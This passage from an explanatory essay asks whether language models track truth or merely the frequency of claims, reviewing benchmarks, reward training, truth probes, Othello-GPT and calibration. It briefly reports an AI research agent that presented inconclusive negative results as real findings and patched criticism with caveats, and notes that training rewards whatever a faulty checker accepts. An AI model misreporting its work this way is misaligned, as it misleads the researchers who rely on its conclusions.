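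Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of the pretraining text and ignored the fine-tuning examples, so they may have missed documents that contained the answers. They think this is unlikely for such simple problems, but describe their findings as evidence rather than proof. The problems were also much easier than those in *TheoPhysEval*.

If the findings are right, they support the critic's description but not the conclusion that the models don't track truth. A model that has learned from many documents to calculate

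slope = (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁)

gives an answer that depends on the numbers in the question. The method came from other people, as it does for nearly every student, but using a borrowed method correctly is a way of tracking the facts in the problem. As in the bat-and-ball puzzles, frequent steps compete with truth-tracking only where the frequent step is the wrong one.

Researchers can look for correct answers that no training text gave by changing the numbers in problems a model already solves, much as they alter famous puzzles. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a version that changes a single number. GSM-Symbolic, which *ReverseMath* (2026) summarises, turns problems into templates and fills in different values. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which models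 often failed on renumbered problems because of arithmetic errors or invalid steps. Such errors aren't memorised answers, and *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes that new numbers also change the mathematics.

*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) removed the question from each problem and left only the information. GPT-4o still gave the answer to the missing question 37% of the time. Some models also wrote exactly the same reasoning as when the question was included, which suggests that they had seen very similar problems in training. The 37% may not all come from memory, though, because the question can sometimes be inferred. Most readers could guess it if told that a shop sold 12 pens at £2 each.

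*MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic, and even the larger models reverted to the ordinary rules more often than chance would explain. Almost everything in a model's training text agrees with the ordinary rules, so frequency favors them about as strongly as it can. People who learned new rules for addition would probably make similar mistakes.

The models in these tests are now old, but *TheoPhysEval* reports similar errors in newer ones. When the agents using Gemini and GLM could search the web, they applied published five-dimensional formulas to a problem that had moved the calculation to four dimensions. On a different problem, Opus used starting values from a paper instead of those in the question, but only when it had web access. The error that frequency-matching predicts therefore does occur, but Astra, the best agent, got both problems right.

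The number of steps also matters. Suppose a problem has 12 steps, the most common step is valid 90% of the time, and any invalid step spoils the answer. A model that always took the most common step would solve 0.9¹², or 28%, of these problems. To solve 92%, as Astra and Opus did without web search, it would have to take a valid step 99.3% of the time. This calculation assumes that a model can't find and correct its mistakes, but current agents often can.

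### Checked answers and running code

Developers can train models to prefer valid steps over common ones by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. In one common form of this training, the reward competes with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. If p(a) is the model's earlier probability of giving answer a, and r(a) is 1 when the answer passes and 0 when it fails, the ideal result is

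new p(a) = p(a) · e^(r(a)/β) / Z,

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose that a model gives the right answer 10% of the time, a popular wrong answer 60% of the time and other wrong answers 30% of the time. With β = 0.25, the right answer's weight grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. Its probability rises to 86%, and that of the popular wrong answer falls to 9%.

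However, this training can make a right answer common only if the model already finds it occasionally, because an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. The training also reinforces whatever answers the check accepts, even when the check is wrong. If developers had checked answers against the faulty solutions that Chandra and colleagues later corrected, they would have taught the model to avoid the true answers.

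This requires many problems with known answers, which developers can generate. *ReverseMath* describes one way to do so by hiding a number in an existing problem and supplying the original answer instead. "How much do six tickets at £4 each cost?" becomes "How many tickets at £4 each cost £24?" A program can check the answer even if no one has written out that problem before.

After training, the model can no longer get at the facts this way unless it can still run a check. Reynolds describes a model that writes a function, runs it, reads the error message or failed test, and revises the code. The result depends on what the code does, not on what people usually write about such code. One problem in *TheoPhysEval* is about the flow of air or water over a flat plate, and the expected solution is to simulate it numerically. An agent that runs the simulation gets a number it couldn't have remembered.

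Running code checks only what the code represents. A program that correctly applies the five-dimensional formulas will still give the wrong answer for four dimensions, and its output may not reveal the mistake. Reynolds expects each route to help only with the tasks that need it, so access to records would help with missing facts, and running code would help with faulty programs. The physics results are broadly consistent with this. Web search added little for models that already remembered the literature. In *PHYRD*, tools helped four of the five models complete more of the changed problems, but conceptual errors remained.

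### Fields where answers are harder to check

Physics calculations and formal proofs are unusually easy to check, so success there may not carry over to other fields. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended tasks.

Their main evidence is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers on AI, with six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers. The agent had done all the programming without help, but the reviewers rejected both of its papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had tested promising ideas on small or artificial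 datasets and then presented inconclusive negative results as real findings. When automated reviewers criticised the work, it added caveats instead of redesigning the study.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The main experiment used Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than the models in *TheoPhysEval*, though a second model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. A paper can also be poor for reasons that have little to do with truth, such as dense writing. But an agent that treats an inconclusive test as evidence against a hypothesis is not letting its answer depend on the facts. No program had checked whether the conclusions followed, and the agent could finish the task without finding out.

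Mathematics and physics are favourable partly because answers can be checked, and partly because their truths are closely connected, so a model can use some to work out others. Matthieu Queloz, in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025), examines the hope that models will improve by exploiting such connections. If the truths in a field are systematic, they support and imply each other as well as being consistent, and a model could use these connections to fill gaps in its training text and correct errors. The distances to City 50337 are a simple example, because they fit only one place on the map.

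Some checkable answers aren't connected in this way. Records can show a stranger's birthday, but if no training text gives the date, a model without those records can only guess, however well it reasons.

Queloz himself is concerned with questions about what people ought to do. He draws on philosophers who argue that truths about values are largely unsystematic, because values such as honesty and kindness can conflict with no further principle to settle which should give way. Knowing what someone should do in a hundred cases might then be little help with the next one. To the extent that this is right, Queloz argues, it will be harder for models to make progress on such questions, and people should rely on them less when deciding what to do. Philosophers who think a single principle underlies morality would reject his premise. But even they have no equivalent of Lean to decide the hard cases,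 so a developer who wanted to reward right answers would have to ask human raters, and the model would learn to follow the raters' judgments.

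## Do probes of internal states find truth or something that goes with it?

Researchers can inspect the calculations a model performs before it answers. If a model that repeats a myth internally marked it as false, that would be strong evidence that the model does more than repeat common claims. Researchers have looked for such marks with probes, and many probes separate true statements from false ones very accurately. But most of the true statements in these tests are also what most writers would say, so, as with quiz questions, high accuracy alone doesn't show whether a probe detects truth or what people commonly write.

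### How to train a probe

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes as input. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. In models of this kind, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so researchers usually record activations at or near the end of a statement, where they can reflect all or nearly all of its words.

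Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a typical procedure. They took 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, and ran each one through the model. At each layer they stored the activations h and subtracted their average. Then they adjusted a list of weights w until

p(true) = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

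matched the true-or-false labels of 1,116 statements as closely as possible. Here w · h is a weighted sum of the activations, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Finally, they tested the probe on the other 478 statements. The probe is linear because it uses only a weighted sum, and it has access to the activations but not the words. If statements further along the direction w tend to be true, researchers call w a truth direction.

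A simpler method subtracts the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones and uses the difference as the probe's direction. If each activation were two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones, the direction would be (2, 0), and the probe's output would depend only on the first number.

A probe's high score on new statements shows that the activations contain something that separates statements labelled true from those labelled false. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that this need not be truth, because a probe learns to predict the labels. Researchers can only label statements they are sure are true or false, and for those statements "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online".

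Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30b, using a method from Azaria and Mitchell. The probes were right 69% to 97% of the time when tested on a topic left out of the training. Those tested on scientific facts scored 81% to 83%, but accuracy fell to 37% to 41% when Levinstein and Herrmann inserted "not" into such statements. Adding 550 negated statements about companies to a larger training set raised it to only 53% to 60%. A probe that ignored "not" and detected whether the other words belonged together would get the negated statement wrong whenever it got the original right, and vice versa, so a score of 82% would become 18%. The actual scores suggest that the probes relied partly on something like this.

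*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that a probe's success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the kind of probe, so failures on these statements may not be the probe's fault.

### Looking for truth without labels

Labels also restrict a probe to what people already know. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search, which uses no labels and relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

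The researcher writes each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the activations for both versions. Subtracting the average of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and likewise for "No", is meant to stop the probe from merely detecting which word comes last. The probe then gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average of

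[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises the probe unless one probability is close to zero. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both at 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, these probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by beginning the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model was 82.1% before and 83.8% after. The activations therefore contained correct information that the answers didn't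 reflect. However, several datasets asked about a text in the prompt, such as whether a film review was positive. Success on these questions shows that a model has processed the review, but is little evidence of how it handles popular claims from its training text.

When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b with plain statements and their negations, the loss was very low, between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. Accuracy can't fall below 50% because the method doesn't determine which of its two groups is the true one, and researchers use whichever assignment scores better. At two of the three layers tested, the probe's average output was at least 0.97 for statements without "not" and at most 0.04 for negated ones. It had learned to detect negation, even though the subtraction was supposed to prevent this.

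They also prove that consistency can't isolate truth. For any proposition A, Pr(A) + Pr(not-A) = 1. Let C(x) mean that people commonly believe x, and let A be "x and C(x)". Then

Pr(x and C(x)) + Pr(not-x or not-C(x)) = 1.

A probe could give perfectly consistent probabilities to a statement and its negation while detecting whether statements are both true and commonly believed, rather than just whether they are true. The same argument works with many other properties in place of being commonly believed.

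In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. Setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h gives a consistency loss of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0 and a confidence loss of min(h, 1 − h)² = 0. For example, h could be 1 whenever most passages in the training text answer "Yes", and a probe for frequency would then score as well under this method as a probe for truth.

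The proof shows that such probes could exist, but not that training would find them. To test whether training finds them, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. In another test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and gave her opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

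The test with random words shows that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent. The test with Alice is closer to the problem of popular falsehoods, because a model needs to represent what people think to predict what they write. But in both tests the review's sentiment was still visible in the activations, though less prominent, so a probe can miss information that a model has.

### Separating truth from likely text

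*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) again used labelled statements, but designed them to rule out one form of frequency-matching, in which a probe only detects whether a sentence is likely text. For statements like "The city of Paris is in France", truth was closely correlated with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text (r = 0.85). For negated statements, the correlation was −0.63, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. For negated statements about Spanish translations, it was −0.89. A probe for likely text should do worse than chance on these negated statements.

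To check this, Marks and Tegmark trained a probe for likelihood on ordinary, nonfactual text that ended with either the model's most probable token or its 100th most probable. The probe did well at identifying correct Spanish translations, where true statements tend to be more likely than false ones, but did worse than chance on some of the datasets where true statements tend to be less likely.

Probes trained on true and false statements did much better. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and the same kind of statement with "smaller", were over 95% accurate on Spanish translations. To check whether wording could explain this, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the words alone. The classifier scored 49% on the translations, while the published probes scored 97% in both models.

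Training on only one kind of comparison gave much worse results. A probe trained on "larger than" statements was 7% accurate on "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% accurate in the larger model. The words-only classifier scored zero on the same test. In the smaller model, the probe had learned something close to whether the larger number came first, and training it on both comparisons removed this shortcut.

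A probe might also read information that the model never uses. Marks and Tegmark therefore edited the activations while the model was labelling Spanish translations as true or false. They added the truth direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. For false statements, they measured

effect = (D′ − D₋) / (D₊ − D₋),

where D₊ and D₋ are the model's average preference for the label "TRUE" over "FALSE" on true and false statements, and D′ is its preference on false statements after the edit. An effect of 0 means that the edit changed nothing, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did real truths.

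| Direction added or subtracted | Model | False made to look true | True made to look false |
|---|---|---|---|
| From statements about cities and their negations | 13 billion | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| From likely and unlikely text | 13 billion | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| From statements about cities and their negations | 70 billion | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| From likely and unlikely text | 70 billion | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The truth direction clearly affects the labels. But the direction for likely text also works surprisingly well, perhaps because truth and likelihood were strongly correlated (r = 0.95) in the translations Marks and Tegmark used for this test. Repeating the edits on negated translations would better separate truth from likelihood.

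The experiments make it unlikely that the probes only detect familiar strings of words, but they don't rule out the kind of frequency-matching that critics' arguments mostly depend on. Suppose a model stores the country most often given as the location of Paris, compares it with the country in the sentence, and reverses the result if the sentence contains "not". It would correctly classify "Paris is not in Australia" even if nobody had ever written that sentence. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that the uncontroversial statements they used can't separate truth from what people widely believe.

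### How frequency can produce a truth direction

A model that stores common answers could develop a truth direction in this way. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained very small models on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, much like "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. "Correct" here meant only that the attribute was the one most often paired with the subject.

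Distinguishing true sequences from false ones helps a model to predict the second attribute. If the first attribute is wrong, the second will be random, so the model should be less confident about it. When there are many possible attributes, the average saving in bits is

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

which is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 and 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. Even the smaller incentive was enough. At ρ = 0.99, the model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training steps, and after about 7,500 a linear probe could separate true sequences from false ones. The model did this by comparing the attribute it had stored with the one in the sequence. Small models trained on ordinary factual sentences, paired in the same way, developed similarly.

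This account holds for larger models only if false statements tend to appear together in real text. As evidence that they do, Ravfogel and colleagues cite a collection of news articles in which two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance predicts. This is weak evidence, because the label marks events that an article says did not happen, and the article can be right about that.

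Better evidence comes from Llama-3-8B, which gave the right answer about 4.6 times as much probability after true sentences as after two false ones. After the false sentences, adding the truth direction to the model's activations tended to raise that probability. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their mechanism as only one way a truth direction might arise.

Still, it makes a truth direction much weaker evidence by itself. A frequency-matcher trained on text like this would develop one, so finding one doesn't strongly favour either hypothesis. The false attributes were also random, like the mistakes that Krestnikov's models could reject. If one false attribute had been the most common for some subject, and nothing else in the text had counted against it, the model would presumably have placed that falsehood on the true side of the direction.

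### New wording and harder statements

A representation of truth should also work for statements that look very different from those used to find it. Poulis and colleagues tested this at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a probe that always ranks the false statement higher.

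In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements about cities classified similar statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 its accuracy on negated statements was close to 0. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified both correctly. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar change in LLaMA-2 and suggested that the early layers represent how closely two things are associated, such as Beijing and China. Early layers would then resemble the loosest kind of frequency-matching, while later layers would reflect what the sentence asserts. A study of only one layer could support either description, depending on the layer.

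Some probes worked across very different subjects. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 scored 0.96 on average on simple statements about cities. But probes trained on expressions with two operations scored below 0.65 on expressions with three. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the activations contained information about these statements, but in a different direction.

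One possible explanation is that truth directions fail when there is no common answer to retrieve. Simple sums and the locations of cities appear often in training text, while most expressions with three operations probably don't appear at all. Another is that small models can't do the longer calculations without writing out the steps, in which case there is no correct verdict for a probe to find. Testing models that can do the calculations would help to separate these explanations.

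The prompt also affects what probes find. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities, the truth directions were almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Probes trained on sums worked even better on simple facts when the prompt asked about correctness. Poulis and colleagues also cite work by Schouten and colleagues in which adding a premise could change how a probe classified the statement that followed. Such a change is reasonable if the premise is evidence, but it means a probe may detect what is true according to the prompt instead of what is true in the world.

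Rewording can lower a probe's score even more. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes an "honesty direction" found using TruthfulQA questions in models fine-tuned on incorrect responses. Its AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded ones in all five types of model tested, even when the rewording only replaced words. A nearly perfect score can therefore depend almost entirely on wording. The direction concerned dishonesty that the researchers had trained into the models, so the result doesn't show whether an ordinary model marks the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA as false.

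Probes have done better in tests of how a model's verdicts fit together. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally, but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its verdict on Oslo is then less secure. They define the stability of a statement P as

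the share of statements x that the model does not reject for which Pr(P | x) > t,

where t is the lowest probability of truth among the statements that the probe classifies as believed. To estimate Pr(P | x), they probed sentences of the form "Given x, P".

Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the probes' probabilities needed only small adjustments to satisfy the laws of a three-valued logic. Stability averaged about 0.88 for the locations of cities and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. When Dies and colleagues repeatedly challenged the models in conversation, support for the less stable statements changed more in 83.3% of the combinations of model and topic, even when statements were matched by initial probability. The probes therefore found something related to the models' behavior. But common opinions about cities and medicines are also consistent with one another, so a frequency-matcher's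 verdicts could be stable in the same way.

### What better evidence looks like

Board games allow a cleaner test, because a researcher can know every fact about the board without including those facts in the training text. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves in Othello. Players take turns placing a disc on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between two of the player's own. The model, Othello-GPT, received only the names of the squares played, never the rules or a picture of the board. To predict legal moves from the actual position, it would have to work out which discs had changed colour.

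After training on 20 million random games of Othello, Othello-GPT's top choice was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network. Li and colleagues then trained another version without the games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This version's error rate on games it had not seen was 0.02%, so it can't have memorised them.

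A probe trained to read each square of the board as black, white or empty was wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer. The same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong 26.2% of the time at that layer. The comparison matters because even an untrained network preserves some traces of the moves. Both probes were nonlinear. Linear probes, which use only a weighted sum, never had an error rate below 20%.

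The linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong feature. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" was up to 99.6% accurate. They also tested what was in effect a frequency-matcher, which guessed each square's most common state at that point in the game, based on 60,000 games, and was right 61.8% of the time. The most common answer is often wrong here, which makes possible a comparison that the truth probes lack.

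Edits to the activations then showed that the model uses its record of the board. Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, they averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. No training game could contain such a position, so copying the moves that followed similar positions is a poor explanation. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a single direction at each layer.

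The board only partly explains the model's moves, because late in the game the model often identifies the legal moves before it has computed the state of every square. The result also holds for other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples.

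So learning to predict the next token can produce internal states that follow the facts, even when the training text never states those facts. These internal states follow only facts that the moves determine. If someone recorded a move wrongly, the model would follow the record instead of the physical board. The training games also contained no popular mistakes about where the discs were, so Othello-GPT's training never set a true account against a more common false one.

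### When does a pattern count as a belief?

In 2023, the philosopher Harding proposed three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern in performing its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The second condition excludes patterns that only the researcher uses. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he doesn't act on them.

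Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, adapt these conditions to belief. They propose four criteria, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it gives consistent verdicts on rewordings, negations and combinations of statements.
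- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when producing its output.

Accuracy corresponds to Harding's information condition. Herrmann and Levinstein don't list misrepresentation as a separate criterion, because anything that represents truth could assign a statement the wrong truth value. The criteria give mixed results when applied to the experiments above.

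| What the probe reads | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in LLaMA 30b, trained with labels | 69–97% on new topics | Poor on negations | Moderate | Not tested |
| Truth in LLaMA 30b, trained without labels | 50–57% | Low loss, mostly from detecting "not" | Not shown | Not tested |
| Truth in LLaMA-2, 13 and 70 billion | High on simple statements | Better when training includes opposites | Good between some subjects | Edits change the true-or-false label |
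| Truth in Llama-3.1-8B | High on simple facts, low on long sums | Good on negations from the middle layers | Poor on harder tasks | Not tested |
| The board in Othello-GPT | 98–99.6% | Not tested separately | Works even on impossible boards | Edits change the moves |

The edits to LLaMA-2 and Othello-GPT also meet Harding's misrepresentation condition, since they can make LLaMA-2 treat a false statement as true and Othello-GPT treat a white disc as black. Herrmann and Levinstein still think it is harder to show that a model uses a belief than that it uses a representation of a board. Changing a disc has predictable effects on the legal moves, whereas the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing. A model that answers honestly and one that deceives would both do better with more true beliefs, but they would produce different text. Labelling statements "TRUE" or "FALSE" is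 also only one task. A thorough test would check whether the same edit changes advice or plans that depend on the statement.

A model could meet all four criteria and still track how common a claim is rather than whether it is true. Someone who accepts whatever most people say has beliefs, and those beliefs may be coherent, cover many subjects and guide the person's actions. They will also be accurate on settled questions. The criteria help to decide whether a model believes something, but whether its beliefs track truth depends on how accurate they are where popular opinion is wrong.

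Myths can help distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for the most common answer, because researchers can label them confidently even though many people believe them. Suppose someone has counted the passages for and against each of 200 myths and found the falsehood more common every time. A probe for the most common answer would rank each myth above the corresponding truth, giving an AUC near 0, while a probe for truth would score near 1. If the probe was trained only on settled facts, a low score would be hard to interpret, because the model might represent truth and popularity separately and the probe might have picked up popularity. Chinchilla's activations similarly contained both the sentiment of a review and the word "Banana".

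A better design would train the probe on settled facts and 100 of the myths, so that popularity no longer predicts the label, and test it on the other 100. The researcher should also train and test a classifier on only the words of the same statements, because corrections of myths often contain words like "not". If the probe did much better than this classifier, the researcher could add the probe's direction to the activations while the model answered ordinary questions about the remaining myths, and see whether the model stopped repeating them.

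## What does good calibration add to accuracy?

A lucky guess raises an accuracy score as much as a well-supported answer does. If a model gives a confidence with each answer, researchers can also check whether it is less confident when it is wrong. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

Researchers usually sort answers into bands of similar confidence and compare each band's average confidence with its accuracy. The table gives an invented example with 100 answers.

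| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 95% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

ECE = 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08.

A forecaster can get a low expected calibration error (ECE) without knowing much. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that someone who forecasts the annual average chance of rain every day is trivially calibrated. That forecast never changes, so it can't be used to tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

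Two other measures can detect the problem. AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for probes, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for anyone who always states the same confidence. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. If it rains on 30% of days, always forecasting 30% scores 0.21, while a perfect forecaster scores 0.

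### Where the confidence comes from

For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the model's probability for each answer letter. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

These figures can differ for the same model and question. A model might write that it is 99% sure of an answer that it gives in only half of its samples. Of the three, agreement across samples is closest to the answer shares that a frequency-matcher copies. Stated confidence is further from them because it is itself generated text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites a suggestion that models may imitate how people express certainty.

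### How a frequency-matcher can look calibrated

Suppose a frequency-matcher answers 1,000 questions, and the leading answer to each has a 70% share of the relevant text. The model always gives the leading answer, with 70% confidence. Of these questions, 706 are ordinary, and their leading answers are true 95% of the time. The other 294 concern popular falsehoods, and their leading answers are true 10% of the time.

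| Questions | Number | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 706 | 70% | 95% |
| Popular falsehoods | 294 | 70% | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 70% | 70% |

The model's ECE over the whole test is zero, even though its confidence is 25 points too low on the ordinary questions and 60 points too high on the popular falsehoods. A second model might give the same answers with 95% confidence on the ordinary questions and 10% on the popular falsehoods. Its ECE would also be zero, but its Brier score would be 0.06 instead of 0.21, and its AUROC would be 0.92 instead of 0.5.

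Researchers therefore have to test calibration within groups of questions and choose the groups before they see the answers, for example by counting passages. Otherwise they could pick out the questions a model got wrong, and any model would look overconfident on those.

Poor calibration within a group of questions doesn't prove that a model matches frequencies. A model that tracks truth but can't tell which questions involve myths might also assign 70% confidence to every answer in the group. Good calibration is more informative, although a model could achieve it by learning that questions beginning "What happens if you" often invite a false answer.

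### Early evidence that models can predict their own errors

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known early tests in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They studied models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly before post-training. When multiple-choice options were labelled with letters, the larger models' probabilities for the letters agreed well with how often those options were right. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration.

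The larger models were also well calibrated on TruthfulQA, but this may not be the test within a group that the argument needs, because the models could see the options, and their wording can give away the right one. The calibration plots also covered every option, including those a model could easily dismiss, so they are weaker evidence about the model's confidence in the answer it rates most likely.

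Kadavath and colleagues then had models write their own answers and asked them whether each answer was true, taking the probability of "True" as the model's confidence. For the largest model, answers with a probability above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers first improved its judgements further, especially on short questions. However, a frequency-matcher could also benefit, since the samples show how large a share each answer has.

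In another experiment, they trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. When the 52-billion-parameter model was trained on trivia, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on completing stories. Its predictions also depended on evidence in the prompt. The model predicted an 18% chance that it would correctly name the state whose rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. This rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

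Such predictions might reflect only how hard a question is for models in general. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text. On questions that only one of them answered correctly, that model's average prediction was 5 to 7 points higher than the other's. So the predictions contained a little information about the particular model. This result is consistent with the models tracking truth through text, but two models that only matched frequencies in different training texts would also differ in this way. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not separate "the truth" from "what humans say".

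### Why pretraining produces calibration

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence by how often its answers agreed. They asked it each question 50 times at a temperature of 1 and grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". If 35 of the 50 answers meant Paris, the model's confidence in Paris was 70%. They call a model semantically calibrated if, on questions where its most common answer has 70% confidence, that answer is right 70% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels.

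The tests covered trivia and mathematics, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models that answered without first writing out their reasoning were well calibrated, and the small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining penalty, which is smallest when a model's probabilities match how often each answer appears in the text. If a model gives its leading answers a probability of 70% but they appear only 60% of the time, lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the penalty. Pretraining should lead to such an easy improvement if the model can estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing.

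A model that has to work through a mathematical problem usually can't do this. When base models wrote out their reasoning on such problems, their confidence was too low. Their sampled answers often disagreed, but the most common answer was almost always right, as expected when the wrong answers differ from one another.

Nakkiran and colleagues describe their kind of calibration as a measure of how close a model's output is to the distribution of its pretraining text. Quiz answers mostly agree with that text, so a model that matches the text will also be calibrated on quizzes. They don't expect the same on TruthfulQA, because its questions are about common misconceptions. Frequency-matching therefore predicts good calibration in a base model, so finding it is little evidence that the model tracks truth rather than frequency.

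### What post-training does to confidence

Post-training usually makes models more accurate but worse calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The table shows four of these pairs, with the post-trained versions used in their normal chat format.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
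|---|---|---|---|---|
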